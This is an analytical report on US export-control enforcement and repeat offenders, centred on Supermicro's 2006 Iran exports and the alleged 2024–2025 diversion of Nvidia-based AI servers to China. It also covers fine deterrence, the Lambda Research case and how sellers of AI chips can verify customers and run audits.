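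The fee arrangement was the most deliberate of these violations. FLIR and a Chinese drone maker negotiated a "market collaboration fee" that raised the price of their joint product without changing the real value of the American camera inside. The fee was meant partly to push the share of controlled American content below the 25% de minimis limit.

These first ten violations took place before the 2021 settlement, so the company could not have learned from it. The eight shipments to Hong Kong were clearly new violations after a penalty, but they were less blameworthy. BIS had only just begun to list addresses without names, and Teledyne had asked its software supplier whether the screening program would catch those addresses. The supplier replied that it was working on the problem, and alerted customers in about August 2024. Five of the eight shipments left after that month, and a Teledyne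 employee first noticed the problem in February 2025.

The missing records reveal more about the 2021 settlement. The two audits had to cover at least the year before it and the year after it, and a subsidiary in Shanghai failed to keep the required records for almost all of that time. The failure continued until July 2023, well after the second audit was due. Either the auditors missed it or the company did not correct it promptly. The camera was worth only $1,000, but the licence required the records so that BIS could check how the company used the camera in demonstrations.

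BIS did not mention the 2021 settlement in the new order or the proposed charging letter, so those documents don't show how it weighed the company's record. The guidelines would have allowed BIS to count that settlement. The concession for acquisitions protects a buyer, here Teledyne Technologies, but BIS brought the case against the acquired business itself.

BIS doesn't appear to have given the company's record much weight. The fixed sums for 19 violations come to about $7.1 million, so the company paid at most 14% of the maximum. Exyte, which also reported itself, paid about 18%. BIS required no new audits, and under the order it can bar the company from exporting only if the company fails to pay on time. Self-disclosure and the innocent cause of the later shipments may explain the low fine, but not why BIS imposed fewer conditions the second time, after the first set had apparently failed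 to correct the problem in Shanghai.

### How common are repeat violations?

BIS's published totals for fiscal 2025 show how many cases it completed, but not how many of the companies had an earlier record. The closest figures cover federal crime as a whole. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*, two of the 36 organisations analysed for fiscal 2025, or about 6%, had a relevant record. The Commission also found two of 45 in fiscal 2023.

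These figures can't be used as a rate of repeat export violations. The 2025 table leaves out 74 of the 110 organisations sentenced that year, because courts did not apply the fine guideline to them or the data were missing. It counts an organisation as a repeat offender only if it had at least one criminal case, or two civil or administrative ones, for similar misconduct in the previous ten years. A company with a single BIS settlement, such as FLIR's in 2021, would appear as having no record.

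A count based on BIS's own cases could also miss repeat offenders, because many violations go undetected and companies change their names and owners. The result would also depend on whether researchers used the date of the penalty or the date of the conduct. All 19 of Teledyne FLIR's violations were penalized after an earlier settlement, but only eight involved conduct that took place entirely after it.

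It will take years to know whether recently penalized firms have broken the rules again, because BIS's cases generally take four to five years to close. A company that settled in early 2026 and committed another violation the next month might not show up as a repeat offender until 2030 or later.

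## What happened at Supermicro, in 2006 and since 2023?

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a server manufacturer in San Jose, California, uses Nvidia's AI chips in many of its servers. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to exporting computer parts to Iran. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The prosecutors did not charge the company, and nobody has yet proved that it violated export controls again.

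### The exports to Iran

The first case concerned six shipments of servers, motherboards and computer cases between September 2001 and March 2003. The Bureau of Industry and Security alleged in its *Proposed Charging Letter* that Supermicro had sent them to Iran through the United Arab Emirates without a licence.

BIS brought twelve charges over the six shipments. Six were for exporting without a licence. The others were for sales that Supermicro allegedly made when it knew or had reason to know where the goods were going, and for export declarations that falsely stated that no licence was needed. The company settled without admitting or denying the charges.

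Supermicro did admit a crime in the parallel criminal case. According to the US attorney's announcement, printed in LawFuel's *One of First Convictions in Country for Exporting National Security Items*, it sold 300 motherboards to Super Net, a Dubai company, for $27,600 around the start of 2002, knowing they would go on to Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security also brought a case against Super Net, accusing it of ordering equipment for Iranian customers.

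Supermicro paid three parts of the government:

| Paid to | For | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Justice Department | Criminal fine | $150,000 |
| BIS | Twelve alleged export violations | $125,400 |
| Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | Alleged violations of the Iran embargo | $179,327 |
| **Total** | | **$454,727** |

The BIS penalty was small because the law allowed little more. The maximum was then $11,000 per violation, or $132,000 for all twelve, and Supermicro paid 95% of that. At today's fixed maximum per violation, the same charges could bring a penalty of about $4.5 million.

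OFAC's *Enforcement Information for December 1, 2006* (2006) reports that Supermicro did not disclose the matter voluntarily. It dates the latest alleged violations to December 2003, nine months after the last shipment in the BIS case.

Robert Abreu, Supermicro's senior director of strategic sales, paid his own penalty under a settlement described in *BIS Fines Supermicro Employee $60,000 for Exports to Iran* (Burns, 2007). According to BIS, Abreu had written an email describing one of the shipments as "motherboards to Iran", although he had earlier sent colleagues a letter about the embargo. BIS also accused him of lying to an agent about when he learned where the goods were going. If the allegations were true, Abreu knew about the embargo when he helped break it.

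Supermicro set up a new export control programme in February 2004, while the government was still investigating. The government monitored the company's exports from then on and had found no further violations by the time of the plea in September 2006. The court took these improvements into account when it set the fine. BIS required no audits in its order, and could bar Supermicro from exporting only if the company paid late.

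Prosecutors wrote in their sentencing memo that the fines were "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). Later events at Supermicro can't confirm or refute that prediction, because it was about other companies. The criminal fine was more than five times what Super Net had paid for the motherboards, so it might well deter a company considering a sale of that size, but it would hardly deter anyone who stood to gain from billions of dollars of sales.

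### Liaw's departure and return

Charles Liang, his wife, Sara Liu, and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded Supermicro in 1993. Liang was chief executive at the time of the Iran case and still is, and Liu sits on the board. Neither BIS nor the Justice Department accused any of the three in 2006.

The company's next serious trouble was over its accounts. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in 2018 and delisted them in March 2019. In 2020 Supermicro paid $17.5 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC also fined Howard Hideshima, who had signed the 2006 BIS settlement as chief financial officer. The accounting violations are relevant to how well the company supervised its managers, though they don't count as a second export case.

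Liaw left during that scandal. Supermicro brought him back as an adviser in May 2021, made him a full-time senior executive in August 2022 and returned him to the board in December 2023. The Indian Express reports that, according to the indictment, the scheme to send servers to China began about two months before he rejoined the board.

### The servers sold to "Company-1"

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the case against Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors call Chang a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, but the company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager.

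Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly got a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Company-1 through its own facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence to send them there.

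Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers under the alleged scheme in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department does not say how much of that total reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States went there during a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

Company-1 was already Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, which ended that June, with purchases of $99.7 million. At least $2.4 billion of the $2.5 billion must therefore have come in the following eighteen months. It would be surprising if Supermicro's leaders had not noticed Company-1, though many suppliers' sales were growing quickly during the AI boom and a fast-growing customer is not necessarily a front.

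Some of the messages that prosecutors quote are stronger evidence than others. In January 2025 Liaw told an executive at Company-1 that they had to speed up deliveries "before May 13!" Gerut attributes the coming restrictions to the Trump administration, but the date fits the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to apply from mid-May. An honest salesman might also have hurried to ship before a new licence requirement, so this message alone doesn't show that Liaw knew the servers were going to China.

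The later exchanges are harder to explain. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw an official announcement of more arrests, and he replied with several sobbing-face emojis. The most damaging evidence would be the encrypted messages in which, according to the Justice Department, the defendants discussed delivery locations in China and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance team.

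### How the alleged scheme got past two audits

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious. They put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which is based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

The first audit began in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to carry it out. He also allegedly helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its servers. An auditor chosen without the sales side's involvement could have checked the leases with the landlords.

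Checking electricity use would have been another way to test whether the company was running the servers. A server with eight H100 chips uses roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so two thousand such servers need about 20 megawatts before cooling. A company running that many would have had a large power contract and the bills for it.

The second audit, in August 2025, was meant to be stricter. Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, physical copies that did not work. Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The Supermicro employee who was supposed to inspect the machines was allegedly elsewhere during the audit, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun reported to Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new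 orders within days.

This audit showed at most that boxes with the right labels existed. If the machines were all dummies, opening one or trying to switch it on would have exposed the scheme. Their storage in warehouses should also have raised suspicion, because AI servers are expensive and soon become outdated, so a genuine buyer has little reason to leave two thousand of them there.

The count probably covered only part of what Company-1 had bought. One of Greg Lui's servers in the Earthmade case cost $281,000, and at that price 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million. Newer models cost more, but the 2,107 servers would have had to average nearly $1.2 million each to account for all $2.5 billion. The comparison is rough because some of the orders came after the audit, but an auditor could still have asked where the remaining servers were.

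### The BIS inspection in December 2025

A BIS officer visited in December 2025 to check that Company-1 still had the servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly set out some of the same dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded the two using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved to the dummies and their boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

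Looking inside the dummies would have exposed them, but matching their stickers to the supplier's records would not have. Checking the identities of the people present would also have helped, because "Michael" was a contractor for the supplier.

It is not certain that the dummies fooled the inspectors. The Justice Department describes them as part of an attempt to pass the inspection, and prosecutors filed charges about three months later. Liang says they did. In a letter to investors, Supermicro (2026) called itself the victim of schemes that had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". The company has an interest in this being true, because its own failure looks more excusable if federal inspectors were fooled too.

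### Where the criminal case stands

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The court had released him on bail after his arrest, Scannell reported for CNN. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious of three conspiracy counts. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a federal grand jury subpoena (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The lawyer argued that the resulting documents might help the defence.

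Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three announced in March. Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw's trial is due to begin six months earlier, so Sun could testify against him before being sentenced if the deal requires it.

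Sun's plea establishes his own guilt and makes it very hard to argue that there was no scheme. But a jury can't treat one defendant's plea as evidence of another's guilt, so prosecutors will need the messages, the business records or Sun's testimony to prove that Liaw took part.

Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had not appeared in court by October. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including two from Supermicro, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

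As of early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against Supermicro, though they had not necessarily cleared it. The grand jury asked for documents about Liaw and the other defendants, and the SEC has separately demanded records about customers, including Company-1. Supermicro says it is cooperating.

### The company's investigations of itself

After the indictment, Supermicro's independent directors opened an investigation with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. On 20 August Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigators had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. The company had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. The board adopted all of the investigators' recommendations for improving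 export compliance.

These findings are narrowly worded. "Current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president and a director until March. The investigators also found that Supermicro had not *directly* sold controlled products to *known* restricted parties or locations. That would hold even if every allegation in the indictment were true, because the alleged scheme used an intermediary to hide the real customers. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment, but only a selection of the other customers who had bought restricted products.

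The findings are still some evidence in favor of Liang and the other remaining managers. Outside lawyers and accountants looked for evidence against them and reported none, and the SEC could punish the company for misleading investors about the result. But Supermicro published a summary without the underlying evidence, so outsiders can't judge how hard the investigators looked.

In 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, and a director, Susie Giordano, led an inquiry that included a review of 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. If prosecutors are right, Liaw was trying to evade the controls at the time and knew of diversion. A review of so few transactions could easily have missed the scheme, especially if the false paperwork was convincing. Giordano also recommended replacing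 the chief financial officer, David Weigand, "immediately", but Gerut reported that he was still in the post 20 months later.

### The shareholder suits

Supermicro's shares fell 33% the day after prosecutors announced the charges. In October 2026 a shareholder sued the company's directors and officers, accusing them of enabling the scheme and misleading investors, according to Lotshaw (2026) in Law360. This is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, so any damages would normally go to Supermicro.

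Investors are also suing the company. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew* describes their allegations about Cenly Chen, a former chief growth officer who left in April 2026. The complaint quotes a former employee who says it was "widely known" in the company that Chen had to leave because of emails she sent. In them, she allegedly asked Nvidia to release chips with serial numbers associated with the diverted chips. Supermicro says she left voluntarily and did not manage its relationship with Nvidia. Prosecutors have not charged her.

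A claim that something was "widely known" in an office is weak evidence. The emails, if they exist, would be much better because a court could see who wrote them and when. They might also help show whether anyone not named in the indictment knew of the diversion. The August investigation did not find that any of the remaining managers knew.

### Singapore's complaint about cooperation

Singapore's police are investigating whether several firms lied about the destination of servers that passed through the country to Malaysia, and have asked Supermicro, as a supplier, for information. On 12 November 2026 the Singaporean government complained that Supermicro had provided only "limited cooperation" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Officials had asked the US authorities for help with the company in July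 2025 and several times from September onwards, but had received little.

Supermicro disputed this a day later. It said it had voluntarily provided information and "engaged with all requests" from Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* It also denied that Megaspeed, one of the companies under investigation, had ever been its customer.

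The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A company can answer every letter and still hand over few of the documents that the police want. Megaspeed could have obtained Supermicro servers through another buyer without being a Supermicro customer, and the ministry did not claim that Supermicro had sold to Megaspeed directly. Lawyers for a company facing a US grand jury may also be reluctant to give documents to foreign police. That would explain limited cooperation without excusing it, and it would not explain why the US authorities provided so little. *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said on 16 November that the two governments had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations.

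### A failure of the company or of individuals?

In both cases, a buyer in a third country stood between Supermicro and customers it could not legally supply, and someone senior in sales or business development allegedly knew. Liang ran the company both times. Gerut points to the similar routes, and the resemblance might suggest that Supermicro did not learn from the first case.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. Shipping through a third country is the standard way to evade an embargo, and the defendants in the other AI chip cases allegedly did the same without any connection to Supermicro. About twenty years separate the shipments to Iran from the start of the alleged scheme, and the company has no known export violations in between. None of the defendants charged in 2026 had been charged in the 2006 case. The $2.5 billion in the alleged scheme is also about 90,000 times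 the $27,600 sale to which the company pleaded guilty.

The company's compliance controls also failed differently in the two cases. In the Iran case, Supermicro admitted knowing where the motherboards were going, and it introduced its new compliance programme only after investigators had arrived. By 2024 it had a compliance team that noticed Company-1, stopped shipments and ordered audits. Prosecutors describe that team as a target of the deception, which is the best evidence for the company's claim to be a victim.

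But Liaw was a founder, a director and a senior vice president, and Supermicro had rehired and promoted him after he left during an accounting scandal. If he and Chang could get holds lifted and influence the choice of auditor, the people with the most to gain from a sale had power over the people who were supposed to check it. That is a fault in how the company set up its controls, even if nobody else knew what the two men were doing.

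The repetition within the recent case is therefore more telling. Between late 2024 and August 2025, two audits and a review of 11 transactions failed to expose the alleged diversion, and the company kept selling to the same customer. A first deception can defeat a reasonable system, but after a third unsuccessful check of a business growing this fast, it is harder to attribute every failure to the deceivers' skill.

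"Victim" is also an awkward description of a company that received the revenue. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, said when he announced the charges that the purpose of the alleged conduct had been "to drive sales and generate revenues". Prosecutors can still decide not to charge a company whose staff deceived it. The 2006 conviction may count against Supermicro in that decision, though it carries less weight because it is old.

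BIS could bring a civil case without settling the question, because it would not have to prove intent. If it could show that Supermicro was responsible for $510 million of unlicensed exports, the maximum penalty would be at least $1.02 billion, more than 2,000 times what the company paid in 2006. Assuming Supermicro did not report the exports itself, the base penalty could reach that maximum if BIS found the case egregious, or half that amount if it did not. The size of the penalty would then depend largely on who at Supermicro had agreed to release the shipments that its compliance staff had stopped, and what those people knew about Company-1.

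## Why do firms break the rules again, and what would a working compliance programme need?

A company may break export rules a second time because the sale is still profitable after the fine, or because nobody has fixed what went wrong the first time. Larger fines make unlawful sales less profitable, but they do much less to prevent violations at a company whose staff don't know that a sale needs a licence, or whose sales managers can hide the real customer from the compliance department.

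### When does an unlawful sale pay?

Suppose a company earns a margin m on an unlawful sale, the fine is f times the sale's value, and the chance of a fine is p. For each dollar of sales, the company gains m and loses p × f on average. Fines alone deter it only if:

p > m/f

At a margin of 10% and the maximum fine for a large transaction (f = 2), a company breaks even if its chance of being fined is 0.10/2, or 5%. A company that expects BIS to fine it for fewer than one in twenty such sales would therefore expect to profit on average. At Exyte's rate, where f was about 0.53, the break-even chance is about 19%.

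Seagate's fine was lower still relative to its sales to Huawei. It paid $300 million after supplying hard drives that BIS valued at about $1.1 billion. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales, which would put the break-even chance of being fined below 50%, though possibly close to it.

The ratio can also exceed 2 for small sales, where the fixed sum sets the maximum. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a $1.7 million penalty against a California company, Coastal PVA Technology, for selling about $400,000 of brushes to two listed Chinese firms. BIS suspended the payment.

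| Company | f | Break-even chance at a 10% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coastal PVA, if it had to pay | 4.25 | 2.4% |
| Applied Materials | 2.00 | 5% |
| Exyte | 0.53 | 19% |
| Bosch | 0.50 | 20% |
| Seagate | 0.27 | 37% |

The probability of detection, p, is unknown because nobody knows how many violations go undiscovered. Inspections add little to it because BIS checks about one in 10,000 exports to China. Most of the risk of being caught must come from informants, bank records and seized phones.

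A fine deters less when it comes late. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine it pays five years later costs it only 62% as much in today's terms, which raises the break-even chance at the maximum fine from 5% to about 8%.

Repetition can make violations unprofitable, because each shipment adds to the chance of discovery. Suppose each shipment has a 0.5% chance of leading investigators to the whole series. After 54 shipments, the number Applied Materials completed, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.995⁵⁴, or about 24%. At the maximum fine, the series would lose money on average, even though a single shipment would be profitable on average.

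A company may also gain more from keeping a customer than from the sale itself. Applied Materials feared losing more than $1 billion a year of business with SMIC. At a 10% margin, one year of that business would bring in $100 million of profit, so a company that counted only money would have accepted up to about a 40% chance of the $252.5 million fine.

The House bill would raise the maximum fine to four times the transaction value. At that maximum, a violation would break even if the chance of a fine were 2.5%, down from 5% under the current maximum. In this calculation, doubling the chance of a fine would increase the expected fine just as much.

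### What the calculation leaves out

A small dealer may not be able to pay the fine. If its assets are worth only 5% of the sale, f is effectively 0.05, and the formula gives a break-even chance of 200%. No fine can deter that dealer, even if it is certain to be imposed, so deterrence has to come from the threat of prison.

An established company has more to lose than the fine. A denial order can close it, as ZTE found, and customers may leave. Preble and Early, in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations*, argue that penalties also work by naming and shaming, and that larger, better-known companies have more at stake. This may be why a well-known manufacturer obeys rules that, according to the formula, it could profitably ignore. The size of the fine still matters to such companies. Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told Kharon (2026), a sanctions-risk research firm,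 that the Applied Materials penalty reflected a perception that big companies take little notice of small penalties.

The formula also treats the company as one person, but a sales manager may earn a bonus on the deal while the shareholders pay the fine, perhaps years after the manager has left. For that manager, f is close to zero unless the company takes back the bonus or the government pursues the manager personally. According to BIS (2026), the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for Applied Materials' unlawful shipments no longer work there. A company could do more before a violation occurs, for example by holding back part of a sales bonus until someone has checked the customer after delivery.

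Larger fines might encourage companies to report themselves, as Early (2019) argues about US Treasury sanctions. But under BIS's guidelines, self-disclosure halves the ceiling on the base penalty, so a company that compared only the ceilings would report a violation if it thought the chance of discovery was above 50%, however high the maximum fine. The threshold drops to 25% if hiding the violation would turn an ordinary case into an egregious one. Early's argument still works for a company cautious enough to prefer a certain small loss to the risk of a ruinous one.

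### Do penalties stop companies from offending again?

No published study appears to track whether companies that BIS has penalised break export rules again. The closest research is on economic sanctions and measures how penalties affect trade in general.

*Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) compared penalties imposed by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, against US trade with sanctioned countries from 2003 to 2015, and found that trade fell after enforcement actions. Their second article, *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, covered the same years and found that other countries' trade with the sanctioned states also declined significantly.

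These results suggest that companies notice when the government punishes somebody else. But some of the lost trade was probably legal, since firms often avoid sanctioned countries altogether instead of working out what they may still sell there. The method would also work badly for AI chips. A server that a smuggler sends to China through Malaysia can appear in the exporter's records as a sale to Malaysia, so declared trade with China could fall either because firms are complying more or because smugglers are hiding more shipments.

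Broader research on corporate crime gives less support for punishment. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and mixtures of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study and how the effect was measured. Schell-Busey and colleagues point to "responsive regulation" as a policy model, in which an agency starts with advice and persuasion and turns to harsher measures if a company doesn't respond.

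The lack of a significant effect from punishment alone doesn't prove that punishment has none. Few of the companies in such research face anything like a denial order and, by the researchers' own account, scholars define "corporate crime" inconsistently. The result also covers offending in general, so it doesn't measure how often punished companies reoffend. The advantage of regular contact with an agency probably does carry over to export controls. Much of the conduct that BIS penalises comes from companies that misunderstood their obligations, and a larger fine can't deter a company that thinks it is obeying the law.

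### Ignorance, misreading and evasion

Kharon's interview with Fisher-Owens distinguishes companies that didn't know a rule from companies that misjudged its scope. The alleged conduct at Supermicro fits neither description, because prosecutors say the insiders knew the rule and worked around it.

Coastal PVA broke the rules out of ignorance. It had no formal export procedures, and a senior executive told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the company hadn't known it needed a licence to sell ordinary goods to a listed Chinese chipmaker. Exyte had a compliance programme, but BIS found that it did not adequately cover deliveries to a listed customer through a local distributor. Training and automatic screening of customers' names would probably have prevented both cases at little cost.

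Applied Materials had a compliance programme, but its staff used it to apply a mistaken legal theory. More training in that theory would have made things worse. A company in that position needs a second opinion from someone with no stake in the sale, and it can ask BIS for a written opinion. It should be especially suspicious of a legal theory that lets it keep its largest customer.

To stop an insider who is hiding the customer, a firm needs to divide power so that the person who earns money from a sale can't release a held shipment or choose who investigates it. Training and legal advice won't stop such an insider. Staff also need a way to report a senior manager without going through that manager. BIS required Applied Materials to maintain an anonymous reporting channel, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations*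 (2026). Such a channel would be even more useful when the suspect is a founder.

### Lambda Research, a company without a programme

Lambda Research sells software for designing lenses and lighting. The software is so widely available that it needs no licence for most customers, but the Entity List can require one even for goods of this kind. Legal 500 breaks down the 66 alleged violations, which took place between April 2021 and August 2025:

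| Alleged violations | What Lambda supplied |
|---:|---|
| 47 | Automatic software updates to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary |
| 7 | Automatic updates to the Chinese firm SiCarrier after its listing |
| 6 | Annual support subscriptions for Huawei Japan |
| 5 | USB keys that unlocked the software for Huawei Japan |
| 1 | Software for a Chinese laboratory on the Unverified List, without the required statement from the laboratory |

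The updates account for 54 of the 66. SiCarrier was not on the Entity List when it got its software licences, but BIS added it in December 2024, and Lambda's update system kept sending it new versions. The company could break the law without anyone deciding to, by leaving that system running and not checking its customers against the current list.

Lambda's chief executive and other senior staff had seen press reports of Huawei Japan's listing in 2019. They looked into it mainly by reading the news and checking whether competitors were still selling to Huawei Japan. Lambda told BIS that an employee had emailed the agency for advice that year, but it produced no copy, and apparently nobody followed up after the employee left. In September 2024 Lambda learned that a competitor had stopped selling to Huawei Japan in 2019, but it did not seek legal guidance until April 2025.

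Ignorance therefore does not explain all of the alleged conduct. BIS charged Lambda with 11 violations over the USB keys and subscriptions, alleging that it carried out these transactions with knowledge of a violation. Lambda reported itself in July 2025, but the alleged updates continued into August, so it seems not to have switched them off immediately.

BIS suspended the whole $2 million penalty for a year and will waive it if Lambda meets the conditions and commits no new violation. Lambda must put at least two people in charge of export compliance, train them within three months and complete an internal audit within nine. It must also report any violations it finds in the audit, and its export privileges depend on completing the training and the audit.

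A suspended penalty does little to punish the original conduct, but it is well designed to prevent a repeat. Suppose Lambda considered another unlawful sale worth $100,000, at a 10% margin. A 0.5% chance of having to pay the suspended $2 million would cancel the $10,000 profit, even before counting any new fine. The extra deterrent disappears after a year, so by then the company needs procedures that work without it.

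Server makers also keep dealing with customers after delivery. A company that screens a buyer once and then supplies spare parts or software for five years could make the same mistake as in this case, but with much more sensitive equipment.

### What BIS expects of companies that sell AI chips

Under BIS's general guidance, a seller may rely on what a customer says unless there are red flags, which it must investigate. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the final destination. BIS can treat one employee's knowledge as the company's own, so managers have good reason to make sure warnings reach them.

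BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 red flags for AI chips and servers. They include the following:

- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or its orders rose sharply afterwards.
- The buyer has little or no presence online, or gives a home address for a quantity of chips that no individual would use.
- The chips are going to a freight forwarder or another business with no obvious need for them.
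- The seller can't establish where the chips will be installed or where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space.
- A company that rents out computing power can't confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

Several buyers in the criminal cases would have failed these tests. ALX Solutions was founded just after the first controls and shipped to freight forwarders, and Janford Realtor was nominally a property company. But many honest data-centre businesses have also started since October 2022, so a seller that rejected every new customer would lose much lawful trade. Smugglers can also read the list, and a false lease or website costs little compared with a server. The most useful flags are those that are expensive to fake, such as a large power connection.

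BIS also wants sellers to check when a customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* advises companies to find out where the customer's parent company is headquartered before shipment. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS recommends that the supplier then visit the site or send an independent auditor, because the written confirmation could be false.

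The 2025 guidance called for extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of these servers, or about 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers at 10 kilowatts each. The November 2026 rule has a much lower threshold, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts to 95 such servers. Those would draw about 1 megawatt, so a 10-megawatt data centre could exceed the threshold by renting a tenth of its capacity to Chinese companies.

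Sellers now have to check a data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), their checks must cover direct and indirect ownership by companies or people in China and the other embargoed countries. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This presumption removes the advantage of not asking, but it may also put an honest seller in a difficult position, because a data centre can have contractual or privacy reasons for refusing to name its customers.

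#### Distributors and resellers

Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through large distributors, which usually supply smaller resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the original seller is generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless it had "knowledge" of the diversion. The reseller is liable, but it may be a small company in a country where US agencies have little reach.

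A manufacturer can narrow this gap by contract. BIS suggests that the manufacturer ask each distributor to name the next customer and pass the export rules on to every later buyer. The manufacturer could also reserve the right to inspect resale records and to stop supplying a distributor that refuses. It could test whether the distributor keeps its promises by tracing a random sample of chips from the factory to the final site. Avellar and Grunewald expect such document checks to work mainly against less sophisticated offenders, because documents can be forged.

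Honest disclosure has become harder to get in China. Fisher-Owens said that exporters used to require Chinese distributors to give the full names of their end users. Beijing has since instructed companies to ignore certain US sanctions, and some distributors may now refuse to do so.

#### After delivery

The November rule extends the seller's duties beyond the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the seller must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. The seller should also keep records of the data centre's checks on its own customers. If the data centre later starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, it must get authorisation itself.

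A notice in a contract won't stop a dishonest operator. A seller with continuing obligations should repeat its ownership checks when the customer orders parts or support. If a supposedly busy data centre never orders either, the seller should ask why.

### An audit that can find missing servers

Prosecutors allege that one Supermicro audit went to a "friendly" colleague and that dummy servers filled the warehouses for the next audit. An audit therefore needs a physical test of the servers, since even an honest auditor can be fooled if they only count boxes. The auditor also needs to be independent, because a dishonest one can report a successful test that never took place.

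To keep the auditor independent, the board or its audit committee should choose the auditor and receive the report, and the sales department should have no say in the auditor's pay, travel or access. An outside firm is usually safer than an employee, but it still depends on the client for its fee. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit outside auditors, which it doesn't do now. The threat of losing accreditation would give an auditor a reason to report bad news to a client.

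The auditor should draw the sample from the supplier's sales records, not from the machines the customer presents. If half the servers have left for China, an auditor who picks from those still in the building will never choose a missing one. The customer should learn which serial numbers are in the sample only when the auditor arrives.

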